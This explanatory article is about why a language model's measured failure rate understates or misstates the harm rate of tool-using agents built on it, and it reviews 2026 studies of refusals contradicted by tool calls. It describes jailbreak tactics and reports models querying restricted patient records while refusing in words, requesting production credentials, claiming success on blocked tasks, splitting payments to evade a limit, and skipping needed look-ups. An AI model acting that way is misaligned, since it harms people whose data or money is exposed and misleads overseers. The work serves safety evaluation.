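# Why a model's own failure rate says little about the tool-using agents built on it

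## What a model failure rate measures and what operators add

A large language model takes a prompt and produces a reply. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and sell access to them, and they usually measure how often a model misbehaves by sending it prompts and scoring the replies. Many customers use the model to build an agent. They connect it to a database, a browser or a payment system, give it standing instructions and let it work through a task in many steps. A company or person who builds a product or agent on someone else's model is called an operator. (Sometimes the developer is also the operator, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT Agent.) An agent's failure rate depends on the operator's choices as well as on the model, so the rate the developer measured for the model is not enough to determine it.

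Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) point out in *Mind the GAP* that a model may refuse to explain how to access patient records, yet run the command `query_clinical_data` with "patient_records" as the dataset when given a database tool. One model in their tests wrote "I understand your request but I must follow data protection protocols" and, in the same exchange, queried the clinical database and exported a document, both with forbidden settings. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models matched requests in plain chat and with tools. They found that 10 to 52% of the harmful requests a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. Each model had the same weights in both settings, but the tools and the wording around them differed.

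### How a bare-model test works

A bare model is the trained model as its developer serves it, called directly with a prompt and without an operator's tools, memory or agent loop. To test one, an evaluator chooses a set of prompts, sends each to the model and uses a scoring rule to mark each reply as a failure or not. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of prompts. Other tests measure failures per tool call or per whole task, so a failure rate is hard to interpret unless its unit is stated.

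The word "bare" comes from *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026). A bare model has already been trained to follow instructions and refuse requests. "Base model" would mislead, because people who train models often use it for a network that has learned to predict text but has not yet had that further training. Writers on agents use "base model" more loosely. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent agents, uses "base model documentation" to mean the papers for the finished model underneath a product.

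Each part of a test can change the measured failure rate. Gringras gave models the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and measured safety shifted by about 5 to 20 percentage points. A model that scored 90% on a test of social bias could score 99% without the answer options. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, results were 19.6 points better in the open-ended form, while on a general-knowledge test used as a control they were 9.2 points worse. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers and another language model judged the open-ended ones, so the differences reflect the whole procedure and don't show that the models behaved more safely in one format.

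The scoring rule matters at least as much. If Gringras had detected refusals by keyword instead of having a model judge them, four of five exploratory findings would have been spurious, reversed or overstated. Even a good judge needs a definition of refusal. Gupta and colleagues counted a reply that opens with a disclaimer and then complies as compliance, and an empty reply as a non-refusal, but another team could reasonably choose otherwise. A model may also decline because it has no database to query. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that its judge may count that as a refusal too, which would make the contrast between chat and tools look larger than it is. This problem is minor for Qwen3-8B, the one small model whose reasons are available. On harmful requests, it cited missing tools alone 1.6% of the time, and missing tools together with harm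 about 12% of the time.

A model that fails on none of 300 independent prompts could still have a true failure rate of 1%, since a model with that rate would pass all 300 about one time in twenty. So 1% is the upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence. The bound applies only to prompts like those in the set, in the same format and scored by the same judge, and not to requests that also give the model access to a database.

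### One run of an agent

The harness, which other writers call a scaffold or an agent framework, is the software around the model. It writes the model's prompts, offers tools, keeps state and determines when to stop. A run, or trajectory, is one task from first prompt to stop, including every model call and tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira's set-up for a drug-trial assistant is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

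1. The harness sends the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator puts before the user's request. Here it gave the model a role on a named trial, listed the data within reach and told it to use the available tools. The operator writes all of this. Cartagena and Teixeira tried three versions: one with nothing added, one that urged caution and one that urged the model to call tools freely.

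2. Along with the prompt goes a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the parameters it accepts. The operator picks the tools and usually words the descriptions. Each assistant in the experiment had four or five.

3. A request arrives. The operator does not write it but does choose who or what may start a run. On six of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed, a deployed agent can start from an event such as a new email and finish with no person involved.

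4. The model answers with text, with a tool call, or with both. A tool call is structured output in which the model asks the harness to run a function, such as a database query or a payment. The operator has already chosen the model version, and settings such as how much randomness and how much reasoning to allow.

5. The harness checks the call against the operator's permissions, if there are any. At this point the attempted action (what the model asks for) can part from the executed action (what the harness lets happen). Cartagena and Teixeira ran their tasks with no rules, with rules that only logged violations, and with rules that blocked forbidden calls and sent back a denial. They scored attempts, before any block took effect. Some operators put a person here instead. Command-line agents in the Index ask for confirmation before editing files or running commands, and some browser agents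 ask only at high-risk steps such as logins and payments.

6. The tool runs, and the harness feeds the result back to the model as more text. The operator chooses what to strip out first; the blocking rules in the drug-trial set-up also removed personal data. Web pages, emails and files enter the same way, and they can carry a prompt injection: instructions hidden in material the agent reads, which it may follow as if they came from its user. Researchers who test for this report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the harmful outcome the attacker wanted.

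7. The harness may write something to memory for later steps or later runs. Whether anything persists, and for how long, is the operator's choice. Gupta and colleagues gave their agents no memory at all. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, reviewed 157 open-source agent projects and found in 128 of them a path from the agent's working files to stored settings, secrets or other lasting state.

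8. The cycle from model output to memory repeats until a stop condition holds: the model replies without calling a tool, the run hits a limit, or a person halts it. The drug-trial limit was ten turns. Twenty of the 30 products in the Index document a way to pause or stop the agent, and four that run autonomously document none.

A configuration is one model version combined with one harness, tool set, permission set and system prompt. Changing any of these creates a new configuration, and someone has to measure its failure rate again or support an estimate with an argument. To learn what a single part contributes, researchers use a matched comparison, in which they change that part and keep the model and the tasks the same.

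Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), who built a method for auditing harnesses, represent the same parts of a harness as H = (A, T, R, Π, Φ, Σ). A is the set of one or more agents, T is the tools they can call, and R is the resources in their environment, such as files, records and accounts. The permission policy Π sets which agents may use which tools and resources. The information-flow policy Φ limits what agents may share with one another, and the coordination protocol Σ covers how they delegate work, confirm actions and check results. Given a user's goal and a starting state of the environment, the harness produces a trajectory and a final output.

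In the drug-trial case, the query function belongs to T and the clinical database to R. A rule that lets the assistant read summaries of adverse events but not patient records belongs to Π. The rule must depend on the arguments of the call, because both kinds of read use the same function. The trained model is part of A. The other five elements come from the operator, or from whoever wrote the framework the operator adopted. A test of the bare model leaves those five empty and scores the final output.

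### Three kinds of failure

Refusal tests count how often an agent complies when a user asks for something harmful. The patient-record experiments above involve this kind of failure.

An agent can also cause harm during a legitimate task by opening records it does not need, sending data to the wrong recipient or obeying an injected instruction. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, looked for unneeded access to records in 374,000 trials with five models and 100 synthetic patient records. Most of their analysis concerns clinical questions that a model could answer without names or other identifiers, although a tool that returned identifiers was available. They planted a marker string in each record to tell whether fetched identifiers appeared in the answer.

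Under the strictest written policy, three of the models (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3.6-Plus) still called the identifier tool in 1.3 to 6.7% of trials. In roughly 48 to 93% of those calls, the marker never appeared in the answer, and a judge reading only answers would have passed all of those answers. This silent access happened in at most 6.2% of trials, so its rate is much lower when measured per trial than per tool call.

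The finding is limited in two ways. Claude Opus 4.8 never made a needless call, and GPT-5.5 made none under the two strictest policies, so having the tool does not always lead to needless calls. Under the strictest policy, silent access occurred only in cases close to plain compliance, where the user tried to override the policy or claimed an approval without evidence.

The third kind of failure is not finishing the task: the agent stops early, returns something wrong, or declines work it should do. Operators care about this kind most days, and it can rise as harm falls. Lee and colleagues also set tasks that did require identifiers, and under the second-strictest policy Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of the look-ups those tasks needed. It had made no needless calls on the other tasks under any policy, so for this model the stricter wording led to skipped look-ups without preventing any needless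 ones. Liu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in agents that completed more of their tasks while crossing more boundaries. An operator who combines all three kinds of failure into one rate will not see either trade-off.

### What developers publish about the agent itself

Many benchmarks test the safety of whole agents, but published results for the products people use are much rarer. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) counts 40 benchmarks, published between April 2023 and March 2026, that measure some aspect of safety in agents with tools, code execution or an environment to act on. As of 31 December 2025, Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety documents for four of 30 products: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30, and no information on third-party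 testing for 23. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page gives the count of agents with such documents as four of the 13 with the highest autonomy.

These counts measure only disclosure, because Staufer and colleagues read public material and ran no tests of their own. A company that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing looks the same as one that never tests. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, and they gave substantive comments on four of the 30 agents. Still, buyers and regulators can use only what is public. For most of these products, that is documents about the model, which Staufer and colleagues warn may give false assurance.

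The Index is now almost a year old. Dai and colleagues' review, from September 2026, is newer but covers a different thing, the tests in projects' public code. Of its 157 projects, each with at least 100 stars on GitHub, 95 had tests aimed at security or safety, and 78 had evaluations, benchmarks or something like red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail). Only eight had tests for prompt injection or similar attacks. Many of the safety tests check ordinary code, such as whether a browser agent's list of blocked websites works, and a test file in a repository does not show that the agent passes the test. The review's 95 of 157 is therefore not evidence of improvement on the Index's four of 30.

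Accident reports cannot replace the missing tests either. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) collects public cases of agents failing, but the disclosures it draws on do not include how many runs had no failures. The registry therefore cannot provide an attack success rate or a risk score for any deployed agent.

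## How one per-call failure rate becomes many system failure rates

A developer who tests a bare model learns how often a single call goes wrong. An operator needs to know how often a whole run ends in harm. Take a run of n steps, where a step is one model call together with the action it asks for. Let h_t be the chance that harm happens at step t, given that none has happened before. The run gets past step t unharmed with chance 1 − h_t, so it gets past all n steps with the product of those chances:

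P(harm in the run) = 1 − (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2) … (1 − h_n)

Reliability engineers call h_t a hazard rate. *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as the failure rate among units that have survived so far. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same product for agents. The product holds whether or not the steps are independent, because each h_t is already conditional on what came before.

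If every step has the same chance p of harm, regardless of what happened earlier, the product simplifies to (1 − p)^n. This is the standard result for a series system, which works only if every component works. NIST multiplies the components' reliabilities when they are independent. Writers on agents often start with this formula. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) calculates that a model with 99% accuracy per step finishes a 100-step workflow 36.6% of the time, and that 99.9% accuracy gives 90.5%. The arithmetic is correct for independent errors that are never repaired. Wang and colleagues treat it only as a baseline, because real agents sometimes recover and their errors often depend on one another.

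### Attempt, permission and check

Harm at a step needs three things to go wrong, so h_t splits into three factors:

h_t = a_t × b_t × c_t

Here a_t is the chance that the model attempts an unsafe action in the run's current state, b_t is the chance that the system's permissions allow an attempted action, and c_t is the chance that no later check, such as a human reviewer or a second model, stops an allowed action before it does damage. In the drug-trial assistant described earlier, a_t is the chance that the model tries to retrieve forbidden patient records. A rule that reliably blocks these attempts makes b_t zero, however high a_t is. Cartagena and Teixeira scored attempts, so their rates correspond to a_t.

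Permissions and checks are barriers, and their combined value depends on whether they miss the same unsafe actions. Suppose permissions let through 5% of unsafe actions and a reviewer misses 10%. If the misses are unrelated, 0.5% of unsafe actions get past both. But if both rely on the same out-of-date list of approved recipients, the reviewer might miss everything the permissions missed. Then 5% get past both, the same as with no reviewer. Engineers call this common-cause failure. It is a concern for agents because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the component that verifies the work often has the same information as the one that did it. The c_t in the formula is therefore the reviewer's miss rate on actions that got past the permissions, which can be much higher than the reviewer's average miss rate.

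A bare-model test includes no permissions or later checks, so it can't be used to estimate b_t or c_t. At most it can help estimate a_t, and only for states that resemble the test prompts. The first step of a run may resemble them, but by step 40 the model's input may include tool results, its own earlier calls and a web page that a stranger wrote. Two operators can put the same weights into quite different states and get different values of a_t.

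The same model in the same harness can also fail at different rates depending on the mix of requests it receives. Reliability engineers call the distribution of inputs that a system meets in use its operational profile. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, tested models that read a chemical's official web page and list its hazard codes. Gemini-2.5-Flash made no errors in 18 runs on substances with one code, and erred in 7 of 69 runs on substances with several. At those raw rates, it would fail on about 8% of requests if four in five concerned substances with several codes, and on about 2% if only one in five did.

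### Two systems on one model

Suppose a developer sends a model 3,000 test prompts and sees no failures. As with the 300 prompts in the previous section, the 95% upper confidence bound is the failure rate p at which a model would pass every prompt 5% of the time. For n independent prompts, solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p very close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. For 3,000 prompts, the rule gives a bound of 0.1%.

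This example assumes that two operators build systems on this model and that it attempts unsafe actions at that upper bound, 0.1% of calls. System A makes 2 calls per task, and its permissions block 95% of unsafe attempts. System B makes 60 calls per task and blocks none. Neither system has a later check, so c_t is always 1. The table treats calls as independent, and its middle rows change one feature of a system at a time.

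| System | Calls per run | Unsafe attempts blocked | Attempt rate per call | Chance of harm per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 95% | 0.1% | about 0.01% |
| A, but with 60 calls | 60 | 95% | 0.1% | about 0.3% |
| B, but with 2 calls | 2 | none | 0.1% | about 0.2% |
| B | 60 | none | 0.1% | about 5.8% |
| B, with a higher attempt rate in its tool context | 60 | none | 1% | about 45% |

A run of B is nearly 600 times as likely to cause harm as a run of A, although the model's failure rate per call is the same in both. The number of calls accounts for a factor of roughly 30 and the blocking for a factor of 20. In the last row, the model also behaves worse with B's tools than it did in the test, which raises B's chance of harm per run to more than 4,000 times A's.

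The tenfold increase is an assumption, chosen to show how much the result depends on it. An increase is plausible, because models in Gupta and colleagues' tests often made unsafe tool calls on requests they had refused in chat. The attempt rate could also be lower in real use than in testing, because safety testers often pick prompts meant to provoke failures, and most of an operator's customers are not trying to provoke them. If B's real attempt rate were a tenth of the tested one, its rate per run would be about 0.6%.

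### When failures cluster

The table assumes that calls fail independently of one another. Without that assumption, if the failure rate across all runs is still p at every call position, the chance that a run contains at least one failure can be as low as p or as high as n times p, capped at 100%. For B with p at 0.1%, the range is 0.1% to 6%.

A thousand runs of B contain 60,000 calls and, on average, 60 failures. If all 60 failures occur in one run, the other 999 runs are clean. If no run has more than one failure, 60 runs are affected. If failures are independent, about 58 runs are affected, which is close to the worst case. So once an operator knows the failure rate per call inside the system, the independence formula cannot understate the rate per run by much, at least when failures are this rare, but it can overstate it by a factor of almost 60. The expected number of unsafe actions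 is the same in every case, so a low failure rate per run does not rule out serious harm, such as 60 wrongful payments in a single run.

Failures cluster when they have a common cause that lasts through the run. A poisoned document stays in the model's context and influences one call after another. A badly worded tool description affects every use of the tool. Some requests are of a kind the model handles badly. Failures spread out more evenly when each step brings unrelated material, as when an agent sorts 60 emails from different senders.

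In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that task failures are independent. They gave 19 models a set of subtasks that require calls to web services, first one at a time and then in chains of up to 20. For each model and simulated environment, they multiplied the pass rates on single subtasks to predict the pass rate on the chain. Excluding environments with chains that no model passed, the predicted pass rate for chains of 20 was 41.4%, and the actual rate was 74.4%. For chains of two, the prediction and the result were almost identical.

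Part of that gap comes from the grading, so the experiment doesn't measure clustering alone. A chain passes if its final subtask is right and the earlier results that later steps depend on are in place, so an agent can skip some intermediate work or get it wrong without penalty. Successful runs on 20-subtask chains made a median of 14 tool calls, fewer than one per subtask.

Other results from the same benchmark are better evidence that failures cluster. The most common failure on the long chains was to do all the work correctly and then deliver a wrong or incomplete answer, and two of the nine environments produced 167 of the 169 cases. Failures also cluster across repeated runs of the same task. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-mini, passed 68.5% of single runs. If every run had the same independent chance of passing, the model would have passed all five attempts on about 15% of tasks. It did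 so on 42%, because its failures were concentrated on tasks that were hard for it.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026), a paper on the reliability of long runs, argues that positively correlated errors make long runs fail more often than independence predicts, but its derivation has a sign error. For example, if each of two steps fails 10% of the time and they always fail together, both succeed in 90% of runs, compared with 81% under independence. The paper's formula gives a success rate of at most about 75%.

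An early mistake that does no harm itself, such as a misread file, may raise the chance of an unsafe action later, and Wang and colleagues collect evidence that error rates rise after errors. In that case h_t grows during the run, and a rate measured on opening prompts understates the later rates. This growth makes more runs fail, the opposite of the effect of correlation at a fixed rate per call.

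### How a system can fail less often than its parts

So far, the rate of harm per run has been at least as high as the rate per call. A system can also fail less often than the models inside it if something catches or outvotes their errors. In System A, for example, the model attempts an unsafe action in about 0.2% of runs, but blocking reduces the rate of harm to 0.01%.

How much voting reduces errors depends on how many errors the models share. Suppose three models answer the same question, each is wrong 1% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong about 0.03% of the time. If a tenth of each model's errors come from a cause that all three share, such as a misleading source, the rate rises to about 0.12%, most of it from the shared cause. Three copies of one model reading the same poisoned web page may share nearly all of their errors,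 in which case voting barely lowers the error rate.

The step that counts the votes can fail too. Tunctürk and colleagues write the failure rate of the system as

θ_sys = θ_V + (1 − θ_V) Φ

where θ_V is the chance that the voting step fails and Φ is the chance that at least two of the three models fail. However small Φ becomes, the system's rate cannot fall below θ_V. An operator who adds a fourth and fifth model to a system with a faulty voting step is spending money on the wrong part.

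A majority vote can bring only a modest gain when the models differ in quality, as an experiment with hazard codes by Tunctürk and colleagues shows. On substances with several codes, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash made 7 in 69, and the small open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-3B made 30 in 70. From these separate results and an assumed mix of substances, the team calculated a failure rate of 3.6 to 6.2% for the majority vote. That is better than the middle model's 8.2 to 12.6% but no better than the best model's 0.05 to 3.6%. If the voting step failed on 5% of substances, most of the advantage over the middle model would vanish.

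The vote made one error in 70 runs on those substances, somewhat fewer than calculated by combining the separate rates. But the experiment used only nine substances, each submitted ten times to each model. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted substances instead of repeated runs, the ranges for the vote and the best model overlapped, so the experiment is a useful demonstration of the method but weak evidence about voting in general.

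Voting can achieve much more when a task breaks into small steps with answers that software can compare. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 system that sustained a million-step task by breaking it up this way and adding local error detection and voting. If errors were independent and went uncorrected, a system would need an error rate below one per million steps to have even a 50% chance of finishing a task that long.

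Repair can also lower the rate by returning a run to a sound state before an error causes harm. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with invented percentages for a run that can be clean, contaminated or failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing for good. Without repair, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps. If a contaminated run also has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about 60% survive, even though a clean run's chance of becoming contaminated is still 3% per step.

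Real agents may not repair themselves nearly as well. Wang and colleagues had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Something flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty state. Because the sample excludes runs that an agent rescued, it cannot be used to calculate a recovery rate.

Repair has its own risks once an action reaches the outside world. If an agent sends a payment and the confirmation gets lost, trying again may send the money twice. Wang and colleagues report that on UndoBench, a benchmark of recovery in tool-using agents, simple retries after a lost confirmation duplicated the external effect in 53% of trials. The same risk limits the usefulness of scores that count the best of several attempts. In Wan and colleagues' tests, every model solved at least 85% of tasks at least once in five tries, but when an agent acts on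 live accounts, its failed tries can have real effects too.

### What a clean test supports

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, distinguishes whether a test has enough prompts from whether those prompts represent the conditions of use. The rule of three addresses only the first, because it bounds p, the failure rate on prompts like those in the test. It does not bound q, the failure rate among System B's tools. If the developer runs 30,000 prompts without a failure instead of 3,000, the bound on p falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, but the test still puts no limit on q, so a tenfold rise in System B is compatible with a clean test. Applying the bound to System B requires evidence from outside the test that q is no larger than p.

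Even where the bound applies, it is an upper limit, not an estimate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) uses the exact Clopper–Pearson interval, which the rule of three approximates. When a test finds no failures, the lower end of that interval is zero. So 3,000 prompts without a failure are consistent with a system B that causes harm in 5.8% of runs and with one that never does. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn that using upper bounds in further calculations to be cautious may backfire. For instance, an operator could spend heavily on guarding against a risk that looks large mainly because it has had little testing.

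Combining several bounds makes this worse. The example took A's 95% blocking rate as known. Suppose it came from a trial in which the permissions stopped 95 of 100 unsafe calls. The 95% upper bound on the share that gets through is then about 10%, not 5%, and using it doubles A's rate per run to 0.02%. That figure multiplies one pessimistic number by another, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that combining rule-of-three bounds this way compounds the pessimism beyond the stated 5% level.

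An operator can avoid most of these difficulties by testing whole runs. If B completes 2,995 independent test runs without harm, the upper bound is 0.1% per run. The operator doesn't have to assume anything about how failures cluster within a run, because the test measures failures per run, and the result already reflects B's tools, permissions and checks. The bound still covers only tasks like those in the test. The test takes about 180,000 model calls. Reaching the same bound with single prompts would take about as many, all without a failure, and the operator would still have to assume that calls inside B fail no more often than the prompts did.

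## Refusing in words and acting through tools

The last row of the System B table is based on the assumption that a model attempts unsafe actions ten times as often with tools as in a prompt test. Whether real attempt rates rise, and by how much, depends on how well refusal training carries over from written replies to tool calls. Developers have mostly trained and tested refusal on written replies, so a model that has learned to write "I can't help with that" may not have learned to avoid making an unsafe database query.

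According to Cartagena and Teixeira, Kumar and colleagues found in 2024 that a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours after people rewrote the prompts, although the model refused the same requests in chat. AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks from the same year, scored refusals and completed harm separately but did not count the runs that contained both. These results are from an earlier generation of models.

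### A refusal and a forbidden call in the same run

In February 2026 Cartagena and Teixeira counted the runs in which a model refused in words but still acted through tools. Besides the drug-trial assistant, they tested five others, which handled client portfolios, school records, personnel data, legal files and cloud infrastructure. For each assistant they wrote two legitimate requests and seven requests for restricted data. Most of the seven used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, such as telling the model to play an "evil confidant", claiming the authority of a senior official or inventing an emergency. One was a plain request with no jailbreak. They tested six models with three system prompts, three enforcement settings and two phrasings of each request, and ran each combination three times. This gave 17,420 usable runs, of which 13,533 involved restricted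 data.

Fixed rules, rather than a language model judge, determined whether a call was forbidden. A pattern matcher checked the final written reply for a refusal. The table shows the share of restricted-data runs in which the model attempted no forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety-reinforced prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
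| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

The safety-reinforced prompt added three sentences telling the model to check authorization before calling a tool and to explain why if it could not comply. GPT-5.2's rate differed by 57 percentage points between that prompt and the tool-encouraging one, with the same weights, tools and requests. An operator who knew the model's rate under only one of the three prompts could badly misjudge a product that used a different one.

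Under the safety-reinforced prompt, 219 runs, about 5% of the total, ended with a written refusal after the model had attempted a forbidden call. All six models produced such runs, which made up from 1% of refusals for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31% for DeepSeek V3.2. The worst case was GPT-5.2 under the tool-encouraging prompt. It refused in 266 runs but attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them. A monitor that checks only final replies would have counted those 211 runs as refusals.

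A milder reading is possible because the scored reply comes after all the tool calls. The model may have queried the database, received the results and declined to pass them on. This gives the user's target some protection, since by definition the reply contains no personal data. Refusing after the call would not help if the call had sent a payment.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, report a result that is harder to explain this way. They gave seven small open-weight models a web address, a harmful task to carry out with the page, and one tool for fetching it. On these requests, 33.6% of the models' tool calls came with a written refusal in the same turn. The models' words and actions did conflict in these runs, but the tool only reads a page, which a model might reasonably do before judging the request, and fetching a page is less serious than opening a patient's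 file.

Every run in Cartagena and Teixeira's experiment had tools, although later papers, including *Behavior Beyond Text*, cite it as a comparison of chat with tool use. The experiment shows that a model's actions can contradict its words within one run. It does not show whether the same model would have behaved better without tools.

The definition of "forbidden" also affects the percentages. In four of the six domains, any call to a tool that returned sensitive data counted as forbidden, whatever its arguments. The neutral prompt contained no rule against such calls and told the model to use the available tools to help. The only warning was a note in the tool descriptions that the data was sensitive. A low score under that prompt therefore partly reflects a policy the model was never given. On the legitimate requests, the rules flagged 3.8% of runs overall and 14.2% of DeepSeek's, so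 DeepSeek's score in particular may look somewhat worse than it should.

### What blocking changed and what it could not show

Cartagena and Teixeira found that, under the neutral prompt, blocking rules reduced the share of runs in which a model attempted a forbidden call and then put personal data in its reply. The reduction ranged from 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 31 for GLM-4.7. The rules did not detectably change the share of runs with a forbidden attempt in any model. The largest difference was 4.5 points, and the samples were too small to reliably detect an effect below about 10 points.

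They conclude that enforcement catches harmful calls without deterring them. Their evidence supports the first half well, but their measure could hardly have detected deterrence. A model received no sign of the rules until the software denied one of its calls, and by then the run already counted as unsafe. Deterrence would appear in what the model did next, which they did not score. They mention informally that some models stopped after a denial, while others tried different tools or reported success on a task the software had blocked.

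One of their transcripts shows why an operator should care about attempts even when they are blocked. In its reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized a jailbreak and resolved not to help bypass security. It then requested four production credentials on the grounds that the access controls would determine whether the user had permission. The controls blocked the requests in that run. In a harness without those controls, the same requests would have exposed the credentials.

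### The same request in chat and with tools

Gupta and colleagues supplied the missing chat condition in October 2026. They wrote each request as plain chat, as ordinary tool use, and as tool use with jailbreak-style pressure, then gave five models 384 harmful requests in all three forms. The harmful requests covered finance, healthcare, education and law. Twenty fixed rules, one per tool, identified unsafe calls, such as a request for protected health information or an approval field filled with "skip_approval".

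Their main measure is conditioned divergence. Let R be the set of harmful requests that a model refused in chat, and let m be one of the two tool settings. Then

Δ_m = (number of requests in R that led to an unsafe call in setting m) / (number of requests in R)

Counting only requests in R keeps a model's overall willingness to refuse from driving the result. A model that refuses few requests in chat has a small R, but its divergence is still a share of those few requests. The table gives the results for ordinary tool use, with the last column calculated from the others.

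| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, all requests | Unsafe call, requests refused in chat (Δ) | Unsafe call, requests not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 54% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 35% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 29% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 17% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% | 14% |

Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-70B refused almost equally often in chat, yet Qwen's divergence was more than twice as high. No one could have predicted this difference from their chat refusal rates alone. The last two columns show that a refusal in chat still helps somewhat in predicting whether a model will make an unsafe call on the same request. Llama made unsafe calls about half as often on requests it had refused as on the rest, while Qwen made them only about a sixth less often.

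The Llama row needs some caution. Llama's unsafe-call rate is 29% here, but it was between 45% and 61% before any intervention in the same paper's later experiments on the model's internals. Gupta and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Divergence occurred even without jailbreak pressure. Adding that pressure raised it to 66% for Qwen and 35% for Mistral, made no difference for Llama or Command R, and slightly lowered it for Gemma. The system prompt often had a larger effect. Adding safety instructions cut divergence from 25% to 3% for Gemma and from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

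A more serious problem is that the wording changed along with the tools. The chat prompts never mentioned a tool, and the tool prompts usually named one, so a model may have responded partly to the instruction to use it. Cartagena and Teixeira give some idea of the size of this effect by comparing a phrasing that named the tool with one that described only the goal. The difference was significant only for GPT-5.2, at 10 points.

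*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* comes closer to isolating the effect of tools. It kept the text of harmful requests from AgentHarm the same and varied only the system prompt, the available tools and a one-line directive. Switching from plain chat to an instruction to act with tools lowered refusal rates in eight open-weight models by between 15.5 points (Gemma-4-12B) and 84.4 points (Llama-3.1-8B, from 94% to 10%). An agent-style system prompt without tools had little consistent effect. Adding the tools but still asking for an answer in plain English produced between 23% and 62% of the full drop.

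This is the best evidence in the group that the presence of tools matters in itself. But some of the drop may come from a difference in measurement, because a language model judged the chat replies, while in the tool settings a program checked for calls to the harmful functions.

*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety* extends the finding to a closed model. Across 1,040 pairs of prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 80.7% of harmful requests stated directly and 69.9% of the same requests recast as tool operations. GPT-OSS-20B's refusal rate fell much further, from 85.2% to 45.0%. The recast prompts also split the task into innocent-looking steps, so the tool framing may not be the only cause of these drops.

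In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) kept the prompts and policy identical and varied only whether the model had a payment tool with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. With the tool, Llama 3.1 70B broke or tried to break the limit in 63% of ordinary runs and in 85% of runs that described the transfer as an internal adjustment. Sometimes it split $2,000 into two payments, which the policy also banned. Without the tool, it never advised breaking the rules.

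That contrast is less dramatic than it looks, because a model without a payment tool cannot attempt a payment. The chat score counts bad advice and the tool score counts bad transfers, so they measure different failures. The abstract also says both tested models complied perfectly in text, but the results show that Mistral 7B gave advice against the policy in up to 18% of runs in some categories.

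### How often a model calls tools at all

Much of the difference between models in these experiments comes from how readily they use tools, since a run with no tool call cannot contain a forbidden one. Under the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no call in 74% of restricted-data runs, compared with 22% for GPT-5.2 and 7% for DeepSeek V3.2. Across all runs, the share that were safe ranged from 21% to 80% among the six models. When Cartagena and Teixeira counted only runs with at least one call, the range was 11% to 24%, and Claude's share fell from 80% to 24%.

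GPT-5.2's score also improved under the safety-reinforced prompt entirely because more runs had no tool calls. Those runs rose from 22% to 67% of all runs, while runs in which it used tools and stayed within the rules fell from about 9% to 5 or 6%. DeepSeek unexpectedly improved under the tool-encouraging prompt for a similar reason. For reasons nobody has established, it made fewer calls when told to make more, and its share of runs without any call rose from 7% to 35%.

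Claude's advantage may still be real. When someone asks for restricted records, the right response is often to make no tool call, and counting only runs with a call excludes the runs in which the model properly declined. The narrow range is also partly a result of the test's design, since the obvious first call was already forbidden in most of the domains. Determining whether a model holds back selectively or just seldom uses tools requires a comparison with harmless requests, but the published results on legitimate requests include only the false alarms, not how often each model called a tool.

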